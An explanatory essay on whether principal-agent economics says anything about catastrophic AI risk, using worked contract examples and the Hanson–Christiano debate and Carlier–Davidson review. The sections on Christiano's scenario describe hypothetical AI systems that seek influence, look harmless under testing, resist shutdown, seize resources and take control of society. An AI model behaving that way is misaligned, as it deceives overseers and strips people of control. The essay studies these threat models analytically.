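# Does principal-agent economics apply to catastrophic AI risk?

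## The principal-agent model and what it assumes

Principal-agent economics studies delegation, or how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act as the principal wants when their interests differ. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that this research counts against catastrophic AI risk scenarios, in which people are the principals and AI systems are the agents. Several AI risk researchers replied that it provides little evidence for or against these scenarios, because economists' models leave out whatever makes them dangerous.

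The agency literature, which studies such relations, has roots in Adam Smith's work. Smith noted in 1776 that French landlords complained about tenants who farmed for a share of the harvest. The tenants took every chance to use the landlord's cattle for hauling, where they kept the whole profit, instead of farming. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) traces the theory from Smith onward. Kenneth Arrow extended the idea of "moral hazard" from insurance to management in 1963, and Bengt Holmström published one of the first versions of the standard model in 1979. Economists still build on that model. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability* (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) uses it to study a buyer who cannot see a seller's costs or effort.

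In theory, the principal-agent model extends easily from tenants to AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, see a clear analogue of the principal-agent problem in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually value when its designers can only write down an approximation of it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe one application, an AI marketing agent whose pay would depend on profit or audience engagement.

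### Hidden action and hidden information

Delegation becomes a problem only when the agent has both different interests from the principal and private information. An agent that shared the principal's goals would need no incentives, and if their goals differed but the agent had no private information, the principal could specify the desired conduct in a contract and penalize anything else.

Economists sort the agent's private information into two kinds. With hidden action (older term, moral hazard), the principal cannot see what the agent does, as when an insurer does not know how carefully a customer drives. With hidden information (adverse selection), the agent knows a fact that the principal does not, usually its own cost or ability. For example, a contractor's cost for a job might be either 6 or 12, with equal chances, and only the contractor knows which. A client who badly wants the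 job done will offer 12, because an offer of 6 would fail half the time. If the cost is 6, the contractor receives 6 more than the least it would have accepted. Economists call such a surplus an agency rent.

Rents arise under hidden action too, though the reason is less obvious. Hidden action also fits the AI scenarios more closely, since the worry there is mostly about what a system does after someone puts it to work.

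### A worked example

The principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the agent accepts, it decides whether to make an effort. The project then succeeds or fails, and the principal pays what the contract prescribes for that result. Success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. Effort costs the agent 12 and raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8, while idling costs nothing. Each side's outside option, meaning what it gets without a contract, is 0. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains.

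Suppose first that the principal can observe effort. It pays the agent 12 only if the agent works, and keeps 0.8 × 100 − 12 = 68. If it pays nothing, the agent idles and the principal gets 0.2 × 100 = 20, so paying for effort is clearly better.

When the principal can't observe effort, a flat wage of 12 no longer works. The agent collects it either way and idles, which leaves the principal with 20 − 12 = 8. Pay therefore has to depend on the result, with s paid after success and f after failure. The contract must meet three conditions.

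- The participation constraint: the agent does at least as well as with its outside option, so 0.8s + 0.2f − 12 ≥ 0.
- The incentive constraint: the agent prefers working to idling, so 0.8s + 0.2f − 12 ≥ 0.2s + 0.8f.
- Limited liability: pay has a floor, here zero, so neither s nor f can be negative. The principal can withhold a reward but cannot impose a fine.

The incentive constraint simplifies to 0.6 × (s − f) ≥ 12, so the principal must pay at least 20 more for success than for failure. The cheapest way to do this is to pay nothing for failure and 20 for success. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 20 = 16. Since effort costs the agent 12, the agent earns a rent of 4, and the principal keeps 80 − 16 = 64.

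The agency loss is the difference between what the principal gets and the 68 it would get if it could observe and contract on everything. Here the loss is 4, the same as the rent, but the two need not be equal. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson 2020), the fullest review of the question, introduces agency rents as economists' measure of how much the principal loses from agency failure. That measure works only as long as the principal still finds effort worth paying for.

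The agent's rent can fall while the agency loss rises, depending on the chance that an idle agent succeeds by luck. If idling never led to success, a bonus of 15 would be enough, expected pay would be exactly 12, and there would be no rent. With the chance of lucky success at 0.4, the bonus has to rise to 30, and the rent triples from the original 4 to 12. At 0.5, the bonus would be 40 and expected pay 32, leaving the principal 48. The principal instead pays nothing and relies on luck, which gives it an expected 50. The agent's rent drops to zero, but the agency loss rises to 18. Low rents can therefore mean that principals have given up on getting the work done properly.

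### Where the rent comes from

In the first version of their review, Carlier and Davidson wrote that agents will get some rents wherever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai questioned this in a comment on LessWrong, the forum where the review appeared. He argued that if many agents want the job, they should underbid one another until no rent is left, and that any remaining rent would look more like ordinary monopoly profit. He also pointed to a lecture with a model that had diverging interests and imperfect monitoring but no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could" and added that rents would disappear completely only under something close to perfect competition among agents. Wei Dai still wanted to see a model in which imperfect monitoring produces a rent and the agent has no other advantage, such as a shortage of competitors.

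The agent in the worked example has no bargaining power, and competition from rival agents would not change the result. Suppose an identical agent offers to do the job for a bonus of 15. Effort would raise its expected bonus by 0.6 × 15 = 9 but cost it 12, so it would take the job and idle. The principal should turn the offer down, because it would end up with 0.2 × 85 = 17 instead of 64. A promise to work anyway would be worthless, since nobody could check whether the agent kept it. The original agent's expected gain of 4 equals what it could get by idling under a bonus of 20, with a one-in-five chance of success, and any contract that gets the agent to work has to leave it at least as well off as idling would.

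The principal can remove the rent if the agent has enough money to pay a fee up front. Suppose the principal charges a fee of 4 and keeps the bonus at 20. The agent still works, because success still pays 20 more than failure. It now nets 16 after success and loses 4 after failure, for an average of 0.8 × 16 − 0.2 × 4 = 12, which equals the cost of effort. The rent is gone, and the principal's expected payoff returns to 68. If the agent can pay only 3 up front, it keeps a rent of 1.

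So the rent comes from hidden action and limited liability together, and Laffont and Martimort also attribute it to this combination. Competition among agents is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove it. A lone agent with 4 in cash earns no rent, but if a thousand identical agents with no cash competed for the job, the one hired would still earn a rent of 4. Underbidding works as Wei Dai expected once the bidders have cash, because they can then compete by offering a higher fee. Competition also helps when agents differ, because an agent whose effort costs 9 needs a bonus of only 15 and earns a rent of 3.

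The fee can be much higher than 4. The principal could sell the whole project to the agent for 68 and let it keep the 100 if the project succeeds. The agent then has a full incentive to work and breaks even on average. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the same solution for hidden information, with the same proviso that the agent must be indifferent to risk and have the money to pay.

| Contract | Agent's net pay after success | Agent's net pay after failure | What the agent does | Agent's expected gain, net of effort | Principal's expected gain |
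|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for effort, effort observable | 12 | 12 | works | 0 | 68 |
| No pay | 0 | 0 | idles | 0 | 20 |
| Flat wage of 12 | 12 | 12 | idles | 12 | 8 |
| Bonus of 20 | 20 | 0 | works | 4 | 64 |
| Bonus of 20, fee of 4 | 16 | −4 | works | 0 | 68 |
| Sale of the project for 68 | 32 | −68 | works | 0 | 68 |

In many textbook models, the agent earns no rent even though the principal cannot just sell the project to the agent. The agent in these models is risk-averse, and its pay has no floor. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) presents risk aversion and limited liability (a floor on pay) as two ways to rule out trivial solutions, and Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, treat the trade-offs that the two assumptions create as separate topics.

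With a risk-averse agent, the loss takes another form. Suppose that giving the agent u units of satisfaction costs the principal u + 0.025u² in money. If the principal can observe effort, it gives the agent 12 units, which costs 12 + 3.6 = 15.6. If effort is hidden, the agent must get 16 units after success and −4 after failure. The principal then pays 22.4 after success and receives 3.6 after failure, for an average cost of 17.2. The agent does no better than its outside option, so it earns no rent, but the principal pays 1.6 more on average than it would if it could observe effort, because it must compensate the agent for bearing risk.

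### What the model takes for granted

Laffont and Martimort end their book by listing the assumptions behind its models and sketching how to relax each one. Five assumptions matter most for AI risk. Some are on that list, and others are so basic that textbooks mention them only in passing.

- Both sides reason perfectly. Before making an offer, the principal works out how the agent would respond to every contract it might propose, and the agent then picks its best response without error. The principal in the example has to know that a bonus of 19 would fail and that a bonus of 20 will do.

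- The principal knows the action set, that is, the full list of things the agent could do, along with the cost and the odds attached to each. *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information* (2021) points out that in Holmström's model the two sides have the same information about the available actions. What the principal cannot see is which one the agent picks.

- The principal knows the agent's outside option, and that option does the principal no harm. An agent that declines the offer goes off and does something else, and the principal is back where it started.

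- Somebody enforces the contract. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that can verify what happened and impose penalties. They remark that this looks innocuous, since in their models nobody ends up paying a penalty, and stress that it is an important assumption all the same. In the example the court also protects the agent, who would not work for a bonus that the principal could refuse to pay.

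- The agent works for pay. It wants something that the principal controls and can hand over in measured amounts, and it wants this enough to put up with the effort. AI systems do not ordinarily draw wages, so something else would have to take the place of money.

Small departures from these assumptions can matter a good deal. Suppose the agent's effort costs 13 but the principal believes it costs 12. The principal offers the bonus of 20. The agent gains 16 − 13 = 3 by working and 4 by idling, so it idles. The principal ends up with 0.2 × 80 = 16, although it expected 64 and could have had 20 by paying nothing. Dütting and colleagues count this reliance on exact knowledge among the drawbacks of optimal contracts. They also describe 2015 work by the economist Gabriel Carroll that loosens the second assumption. In Carroll's model, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions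 and looks for the contract with the best guaranteed result. Under a broad range of conditions, that contract gives the agent a fixed share of the proceeds.

### Why delegation cannot hurt the principal

In the standard model, a principal who is free to refuse never does worse, on average, by delegating than by not delegating. One of the principal's options is to make no contract, which yields a known amount, 0 in the example. For each available contract, the principal correctly predicts what the agent will do and how much the principal will gain on average. The principal then picks the option with the highest average gain, which cannot be less than 0 because making no contract is one of the options.

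This holds even when the agent could do terrible damage, provided the principal knows about it. Suppose the agent in the example has a third option, wrecking the principal's property, which would cost the principal 1,000 and be worth 30 to the agent. Working must now be worth at least 30 to the agent after the cost of effort, so expected pay has to reach 42. The principal pays it and keeps 38. If the sabotage were worth 80 to the agent, expected pay would have to reach 92, more than the 80 that the agent's effort brings in. The principal would then hire nobody and get 0. The 1,000 loss doesn't affect either result, because the principal either pays enough to prevent the sabotage or doesn't hire the agent.

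The agency loss therefore cannot exceed what perfect delegation would have added, which is 68 in the example. This conclusion depends only on the principal's freedom to refuse and its correct foresight, whatever the agent's character. The proof fails if an action is missing from the principal's list or if an agent can harm the principal without being hired. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a contract that was worth signing can still turn out badly.

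In this dispute, catastrophic AI risk means the chance that AI systems leave humanity as a whole drastically and lastingly worse off, whether by killing people on a vast scale or by taking control of the future from humans. An AI system that wastes its owner's money does not count. Carlier and Davidson consider two versions. In the one described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems with somewhat wrong goals gain influence over time until humans have lost most of theirs, possibly with a violent conflict at the end. In the other, which goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a badly specified goal. The resulting accidents could, in the words of the researcher Ben Garfinkel, "perhaps derail civilization on the whole". Most of the people who would suffer in either case are neither the principal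 nor party to any contract, and the guarantee does not cover them.

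## The 2019 dispute between Hanson and Christiano

Paul Christiano set out his scenario in *What failure looks like*, a LessWrong post from March 2019. In it, people put AI systems to work throughout the economy and government and gradually lose control of them. He wanted this to replace the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He divides his scenario into two parts, which he expects to overlap in practice.

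### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help was good. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals people can measure and goals they can't. He also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper with increasing their actual control over resources.

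People would therefore have AI systems pursue proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Pursuing a proxy serves the real goal well enough at first, but stops doing so as the systems get better at it. Companies that used to profit by serving customers end up profiting through manipulation, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors who want their money to do good get advisers who merely convince them that it does. For a while, people notice these failures and improve the proxies. Eventually that job becomes too complex for human reasoning, and people hand it to AI systems that pursue proxies of their own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, since they really do get richer for a while. In the end, humans can no longer steer society.

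The other part is about AI systems that try to gain influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would make influence useful, whereas the goal developers intend is much more specific. But training changes systems gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal before a system is sophisticated enough to perform well just to gain influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Testing may not catch it, because an influence-seeking system would do whatever makes it look harmless.

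Such systems would start by making themselves useful, though occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being shut down. Eventually society would depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Systems that had behaved well to gain influence would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from further cooperation. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a cascade of failures that left them in control. They could also take control without violence, and military leaders might discover this only when they gave an order and it had no effect.

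### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson replied on his blog in April 2019 with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Years earlier, he had argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about a scenario in which a small, obscure AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over the world. Hanson had answered that research on economic growth shows that innovation is mostly small, gradual and spread across many places. He answered Christiano in the same way, by appealing to economic research, this time on agency.

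Hanson distinguishes agency rents from what he calls agency failure, in which the principal gets less of what it wants. Such failure can happen even if the agent earns nothing extra.

1. Christiano's scenario is an agency problem. As AI systems become more capable, they take so much for themselves and serve people so badly that people end up catastrophically worse off than before.
2. Economists have found many factors that make agency relations harder.
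3. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the resulting rents and failures are typically modest.
4. It is plausible that rents and failures grow roughly in line with the activity itself. People who get twice as much value from their agents also lose about twice as much to agency problems, so they still come out ahead.
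5. Anyone who claims that AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied therefore has to provide the argument.

The factors in the second premise include hidden actions and information, noisy results, impatience and risk aversion. Agency relations also get harder when an agent is difficult to replace, when the principal can threaten more extreme outcomes, and when agents can easily coordinate. Some of these factors could apply to AI systems however intelligent they are. Christiano's cascade, in which many systems turn against people at about the same time, would be easier to explain if AI systems coordinated well.

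Hanson's scaling premise holds in a simple case. In the worked example, a bonus of 20 leaves the agent a rent of 4 and the principal a gain of 64. If the value of success and the cost of effort both double, the bonus rises to 40, the rent to 8 and the principal's gain to 128. If only the value doubles, the rent stays at 4 and the principal's gain rises to 144. But rents also depend on how likely an idle agent is to succeed by luck, and that chance can rise without the project getting bigger. The premise is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't follow from the model.

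Hanson illustrates the argument with a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to help run the kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a more capable agent, or when all the available agents become more capable, and he suspects the opposite. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong responds with examples of real child rulers whose protectors deposed them, and argues that economists' models assume institutions strong enough to punish betrayal.

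Hanson's conclusion is weaker than some readers have thought. Carlier and Davidson wrote that he saw the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. In a comment on their review, Hanson denied having said this and pointed to his sentence about the burden of argument. Christiano can meet that burden by giving a good reason why AI differs from the cases economists have studied, even if he doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. The burden is heavier if those cases closely resemble AI. Hanson noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent", but that number means little if hardly any of them deal with an agent that can outthink its principal.

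Hanson also argued that even unusually severe agency problems with AI would not justify trying to solve them so far in advance. He compared such efforts to worrying about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. This argument relies on a forecast rather than on the economics of agency. Hanson told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that AI was at least a century away (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*, September 2019). The case for waiting is weaker if powerful AI arrives sooner.

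### Christiano's reply

Hanson had distinguished Christiano's scenario from an older worry that AI systems might save their income and eventually control most capital. Christiano replied in the comments under Hanson's post that the two were not very different. He accepted that research on agency was somewhat helpful for estimating how much value people might lose by delegating to AI, but not for working out what would happen as a result. He wrote that property rights are not that secure, especially in space, and that if AI systems greatly outcompeted people, people could lose their influence over the stars even while their output rose. He had no strong view on how likely a war was and didn't think it mattered much to his scenario.

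Carlier and Davidson later asked Christiano whether the scenario implied extremely high agency rents. He said it did not. In his view, rents make AI systems collectively better off, which gives humans a new rival. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. AI would probably increase people's absolute wealth too. Without a war or a race for scarce resources, they would be worse off only relative to AI systems, or to other people who used AI more effectively. Christiano considers this a serious loss because people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their short-term wealth.

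Christiano used the same idea to answer the example of the young monarch. He wrote that the child is worse off when the king of a neighboring kingdom gets much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms becomes too complex for the child to understand, so the child has to defer more and more to advisers and loses influence to them. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which more capable agents leave both competitors worse off.

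Suppose that either ruler gains 64 by hiring an adviser, after subtracting the adviser's rent of 4, while the other ruler loses 80 in trade and territory. The table shows the child's total gain in each case.

| | Neighbor hires no adviser | Neighbor hires an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Child hires no adviser | 0 | −80 |
| Child hires an adviser | 64 | −16 |

The child does better by hiring, whether or not the neighbor hires, and the same is true of the neighbor. Both therefore hire and end up at −16, although both would have had 0 without advisers. So agents who earn only ordinary rents can still leave every principal worse off.

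However, the rivalry causes almost all of the damage in this model. If the advisers were perfectly loyal and took no rent, each ruler would gain 68 from hiring but still end up at −12. The model also leaves out the influence that the child gives up, which is the part of Christiano's answer that depends on the advisers' loyalty.

### Hanson's rejoinder

Hanson thought Christiano had changed his position. He replied that the fear of losing relative wealth is very old, whereas Christiano had presented his worry as new. Christiano had written about people getting what they measure instead of what they want, and about machines that seem helpful while subtly gaining influence. Hanson regarded these as agency problems. He was also unconvinced by the point about space. He argued that people have not bothered to define property rights there because they can hardly use them yet, and he expected them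 to work harder on it once the rights became valuable.

Hanson had not changed his mind by September. He told AI Impacts that Christiano's reply had left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought the agency problem was the whole point of the post. He now understood Christiano to be worried about the redistribution of wealth. Hanson said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and that he did not see why AI would do so more, or more suddenly, than other changes, or why it called for early effort.

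### What agents earn and what they do with it

Christiano's reply depends on the difference between what an agent gains while doing a task and what it later does with those gains. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal. In the worked example, the agent could spend its rent of 4 on a weapon and do 1,000 worth of damage. The rent would still be 4, and the principal would still have made 64 on the project. Carlier and Davidson conclude that rents are too narrow a measure of harm from AI, because an outcome can be very bad even when rents are low.

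The standard model can still cover harm that comes later, however. A principal who foresaw the shooting would count the 1,000 as a cost of hiring and would hire nobody. The harm therefore happens only if the principal fails to foresee it or if refusing to hire does little to prevent it. Christiano says that humans are made worse off "as a class", which points to the second possibility.

Suppose a million principals each hire an AI agent and gain 64. Together, the agents' rents create a 10% chance of a conflict in which every principal would lose 1,000. Each principal has an expected loss of 100, so it is 36 worse off on average than if nobody had hired an agent. But if the danger is proportional to the number of agents, a principal who refuses to hire one gives up 64 and reduces its own expected loss by only 0.0001, so every principal hires an agent despite seeing the danger.

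This version of the scenario is consistent with everything Hanson says about agency. But agency research doesn't support it, because the 10% is an assumption. Carlier and Davidson acknowledge that the literature cannot be used to assess whether AI systems would use their gains to fight people or to take control of the long-term future. Christiano needs other grounds for expecting them to do so, such as his argument about what training selects for.

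The distinction also leaves out much of what Christiano originally described. His manipulative advisers, dishonest police forces and the automated company that runs off with the money all do their damage while doing their assigned work. Carlier and Davidson say that the scenario's failures are not expected to happen while agents work on their delegated tasks, which is true of a later struggle for influence but not of these examples. Hanson was also talking about agency failure, and an adviser can mislead an investor without earning anything extra, so pointing out that rents are ordinary does not answer him here.

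In these cases, Christiano could argue that AI will cause unusually severe agency failures, which is the argument Hanson asked for. He could also accept that people still come out ahead in absolute terms, as he does in his statement to Carlier and Davidson, but that concedes a good deal to Hanson. Carlier and Davidson say that the original post did not make this clear, and they call Hanson's interpretation reasonable. They think Ben Garfinkel also took the first part of the scenario to mean that things get worse in absolute terms. Garfinkel doubted that they would, because life has kept improving since the industrial revolution even though people seem to have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder.

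The two men also value different things. Suppose that people control an entire economy of 100 units today and will later control 1,000 units in an economy of 20,000. They will be ten times as rich, but their share will have fallen to 5%. Hanson once compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, where the most important thing is that the locals respect your property. By that standard, the people in this example would do well. A commenter under his post suggested that this difference in values explained much of the disagreement, since Christiano cares more about whether humans keep a central influence over the universe.

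Christiano confirmed this in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, saying that he often thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Carlier and Davidson are not entirely sure why people's share of influence should matter rather than the total amount. They suggest the reason is that resources are finite, so one party's influence comes at the expense of another's. This makes sense for stars and land, but less so for medical knowledge, which people can use without leaving less for anyone else.

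Economists have raised concerns about power that do not depend on agency rents. Roger Myerson warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI's productivity gains may come with a concentration of global power that could undermine vital political institutions. Christiano's worry about influence can therefore be serious even if Hanson is right about agency.

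### How rents could make AI systems rich

Hanson and Christiano agree that agency rents are what could make AI systems themselves rich. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what the slaves earned above subsistence. The owners of AI could likewise take most of the wealth it creates, leaving the AI systems only their rents. Christiano said computers would not become rich just by being smarter than humans. Carlier and Davidson infer that if AI systems can extract little or no rent, they probably won't have much influence over the future.

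This makes it harder for Christiano to rely on ordinary rents. In the worked example, the agent gains 4 and the principal gains 64, so the agent receives about 6% of the total. If both save everything and earn the same return, the agent's share stays at 6% no matter how many projects they complete. The agent would overtake the principal if it saved everything and the principal saved less than a sixteenth of its gains. The agent could also catch up by earning a higher return. If it started with 4 and earned 10% a year, while the principal started with 64 and earned 5%, this would take about sixty years. Carlier and Davidson point out that some AI systems could not save at all, because their owners will switch them off after use.

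AI systems could also gain influence without getting rich. Carlier and Davidson note that an agent can take its rents in many forms, including influence over people. In Christiano's example of the military leaders whose orders have no effect, the AI systems don't need savings because they already run the army.

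## The 2020 review by Carlier and Davidson

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* on LessWrong in February 2020, ten months after Hanson's post. They asked whether economists' findings about agency make an AI catastrophe more or less plausible, but did not try to estimate how likely one is.

### Scenarios, economists and search

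Carlier and Davidson tested Christiano's gradual scenario and the sudden one that goes back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They call the sudden scenario a risk from "accidents", Garfinkel's term. For each scenario, they asked whether existing findings count against it and whether new models built for the purpose would be informative. They then listed difficulties that would affect a much wider range of AI scenarios.

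Carlier and Davidson's verdict does not cover the case where people know that an AI system could do something catastrophic but use it anyway because they are competing with others, perhaps in a war. They suspected that economic models would confirm that people take such risks when competition is fierce enough, but they left the case out because they thought it belonged to public economics, which studies harm to outsiders. The million principals who hire agents despite a danger they all foresee are in much the same position as these competitors.

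Carlier and Davidson drew on published papers and textbooks, Christiano's answers about his own scenario, and conversations with economists. Microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that a principal who overlooks a harmful action could easily end up rewarding it. Takuro Yamashita, also a microeconomist, said that theorists could model a principal with limited reasoning but mostly hadn't, because of the questions they were asking. Carlier and Davidson also thank Philip Trammell, Christiano, Garfinkel and Hanson for comments and discussion.

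After "extensive searching", which included talking to several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. They don't say which databases or search terms they used, or how many papers they looked at.

### The five difficulties

Carlier and Davidson rank their general difficulties from most to least serious.

1. Economists rarely model an agent who is more capable than its principal.
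2. The models are brittle, meaning that their results can change a great deal when the assumptions change a little.
3. Agency rents are too narrow a measure, because AI could do harm that is not a rent.
4. The models typically assume that somebody enforces the contract.
5. They also typically assume that the agent works for pay.

Enforcement and pay come last on the list because Carlier and Davidson thought these assumptions might hold for AI, or that economists could adapt them. They expected people to stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to a contract, and they thought computing power could replace wages. They mention neither difficulty in their conclusion, but they do mention unawareness, which isn't on the list because they had already dealt with it under the accident scenario.

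Carlier and Davidson don't always follow their own warning about rents. They write that the accident scenario implies very high agency rents, but the harm they have in mind is the principal's loss, which can be large even when the agent gains little. For example, an agent might wreck property worth 1,000 for a private benefit of 30.

### The verdict

Carlier and Davidson conclude that economists' findings "don't provide much evidence for or against these scenarios", for different reasons in each case. Christiano's scenario requires only ordinary rents, and its largest losses come later, outside the agency relation. The accident scenario depends on a principal overlooking a harmful action, which most models rule out from the start.

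Carlier and Davidson do think new models could estimate how much rent AI agents would be able to extract. They call this a tractable research question and found no existing work on it. The answer would matter for Christiano's scenario and many others. They were much less hopeful about modeling accidents, because the results would follow directly from the modeler's assumptions.

Carlier and Davidson tentatively suggest that rents would be higher for tasks that are complex or hard to monitor, and lower where agents compete. They add that AI agents may face a lot of competition because they are easy to copy. This last argument is weaker than it looks. *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents*, which they quote, describes a principal who uses an auction to pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. Copies of one system all have the same incentive problem, so the principal gains nothing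 by choosing among them. Competition between different systems, some easier to motivate than others, would lower rents more.

It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI system to earn a rent. Carlier, who posts on LessWrong as apc, suggested in a comment that some kinds of system would earn rents and others would not. He guessed that the distinction might be between a single agent that maximizes a goal, as in Bostrom's work, and a collection of AI services that each do a limited job.

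One commenter thanked Carlier and Davidson for their work "even if the conclusion is 'nope, doesn't pan out.'" Carlier replied that he wouldn't describe it that way. He said existing research supports few conclusions, but the rents of AI agents are an important consideration and new models could help estimate them.

### The brittleness argument

Economists study particular agency relationships under detailed assumptions. They have no model that covers every case, and a result from one model may not hold in another. Carlier and Davidson quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, according to which "very few general results can be obtained about the form of optimal contracts". The textbook adds that applied work gets sharper results by adding structure to the problem. Carlier and Davidson infer that it is unsurprising that existing models contain no disasters, since economists built them for very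 different situations.

The condition that Holmström derived in 1979 shows where the sensitivity comes from. It applies to a risk-averse agent whose effort the principal cannot see. For each possible result, let p be its probability if the agent works and q its probability if the agent idles. The best contract sets the pay w for that result so that

1/u′(w) = λ + μ(1 − q/p)

Here u′(w) is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from a little more money. It shrinks as pay rises, so the left side of the equation grows with pay. λ and μ are positive, the same for every result, and set so that the participation and incentive constraints hold. Pay is therefore highest for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, p/q, which is the strongest evidence that the agent worked. A result's value to the principal does not appear in the equation and matters only for deciding whether effort is worth paying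 for.

Suppose a project can end in a loss of 100, a gain of 80 or a gain of 100. Effort costs the agent 12, as before, and makes the gain of 80 much more likely. Without effort, the project tends to end in the loss or, by luck, the gain of 100. The table gives the cheapest contract that gets the agent to work, both for the risk-averse agent described earlier, whose pay has no floor, and for the risk-neutral agent with no cash.

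| Result for the principal | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Likelihood ratio | Pay, risk-averse agent | Pay, risk-neutral agent with no cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −5.1 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 38.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −5.1 | 0 |

Both agents earn the most for the middle result, although the principal prefers the best one. The risk-averse agent pays the same penalty for the best result as for the worst. A bonus for the best result would reward idling, because that result is twice as likely when the agent idles as when it works. The agent with no cash receives 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average and so earns a rent of 6.

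If the probabilities are instead 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with effort, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without it, the likelihood ratios become 0.5, 1 and 2, so the bonus moves to the best result. The agent with no cash needs a bonus of 60, receives 24 on average, and earns a rent of 12. The rent has doubled, although the cost of effort and the value of each result are unchanged. Economists often exclude cases like the one in the table by assuming that the likelihood ratio rises with the value of the result, which ensures that better results never earn lower pay.

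So the size of the rent can be as sensitive as the form of the contract. Carlier and Davidson's argument depends on this point, which is not in the textbook passage. But brittleness alone cannot produce a catastrophe. In the example, the principal can always pay nothing and let the agent idle, which yields 16 on average with the first set of probabilities and 12 with the second. If the probabilities were bad enough, a principal who foresaw them correctly would hire nobody. Brittleness therefore weakens Hanson's claim that rents are typically modest, but ruinous losses would require some other assumption to fail.

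Brittleness also limits what new economic models could achieve. Carlier and Davidson accept that there will be no general answer for the size of AI agency rents, which depends on the task and many other details. An economist might estimate the agency rents of a coding agent whose errors are caught at a known rate, but the estimate would not apply to an agent that manages investments.

### Hanson's objections

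Hanson objected to the brittleness argument in the comments. He wrote that thousands of critiques fault economic theory because its assumptions are often wrong and its conclusions depend on them, and that people could say the same about any theory in any field. A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* similarly dismisses such replies as "generic excuses" for ignoring a literature.

Carlier answered that he and Davidson had not called economic theory useless. They had argued that existing models describe different situations and are brittle, and that a model cannot provide insight into things it leaves out. Hanson replied that these were exactly the generic complaints he meant.

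Hanson is right that sensitivity to assumptions is not enough reason to dismiss a theory, but some conclusions are much less sensitive than others. A tax on a product raises its price under a wide range of supply and demand curves, whereas in the example above, shifting a few probabilities by 0.2 changes which result earns the bonus.

The criticism also stops being generic when someone names an assumption that fails for AI and shows that this changes the conclusion. Carlier and Davidson do this for unawareness, because a principal that overlooks a harmful action can lose a great deal by delegating. For the difficulty they rank first, they show only that economists have rarely modeled a principal less capable than its agent, not that such a model would produce larger losses.

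Hanson also complained that the review had turned his point about the burden of argument into a claim of strong evidence. Carlier's reply did not address this complaint, and the sentence Hanson objected to is still in the review. It exaggerates his view, though he had also written that Christiano's fear "doesn't fit with" the literature.

Hanson made a claim about the burden of argument, so he can accept Carlier and Davidson's verdict that the literature provides little evidence about AI and still ask Christiano for a reason to expect disaster. The verdict would contradict him directly if he had claimed strong evidence. However, he based the burden of argument on what he called "our large and robust agency literatures", and Carlier and Davidson dispute both the robustness and the resemblance to AI.

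Carlier and Davidson did follow one of Hanson's suggestions, which was to look for past cases similar to strange future scenarios. They proposed studying security, especially military security, because guards have killed the national leaders and kings they were protecting. They thought such cases were closer to many AI scenarios than the usual agency models are.

### What the search can show

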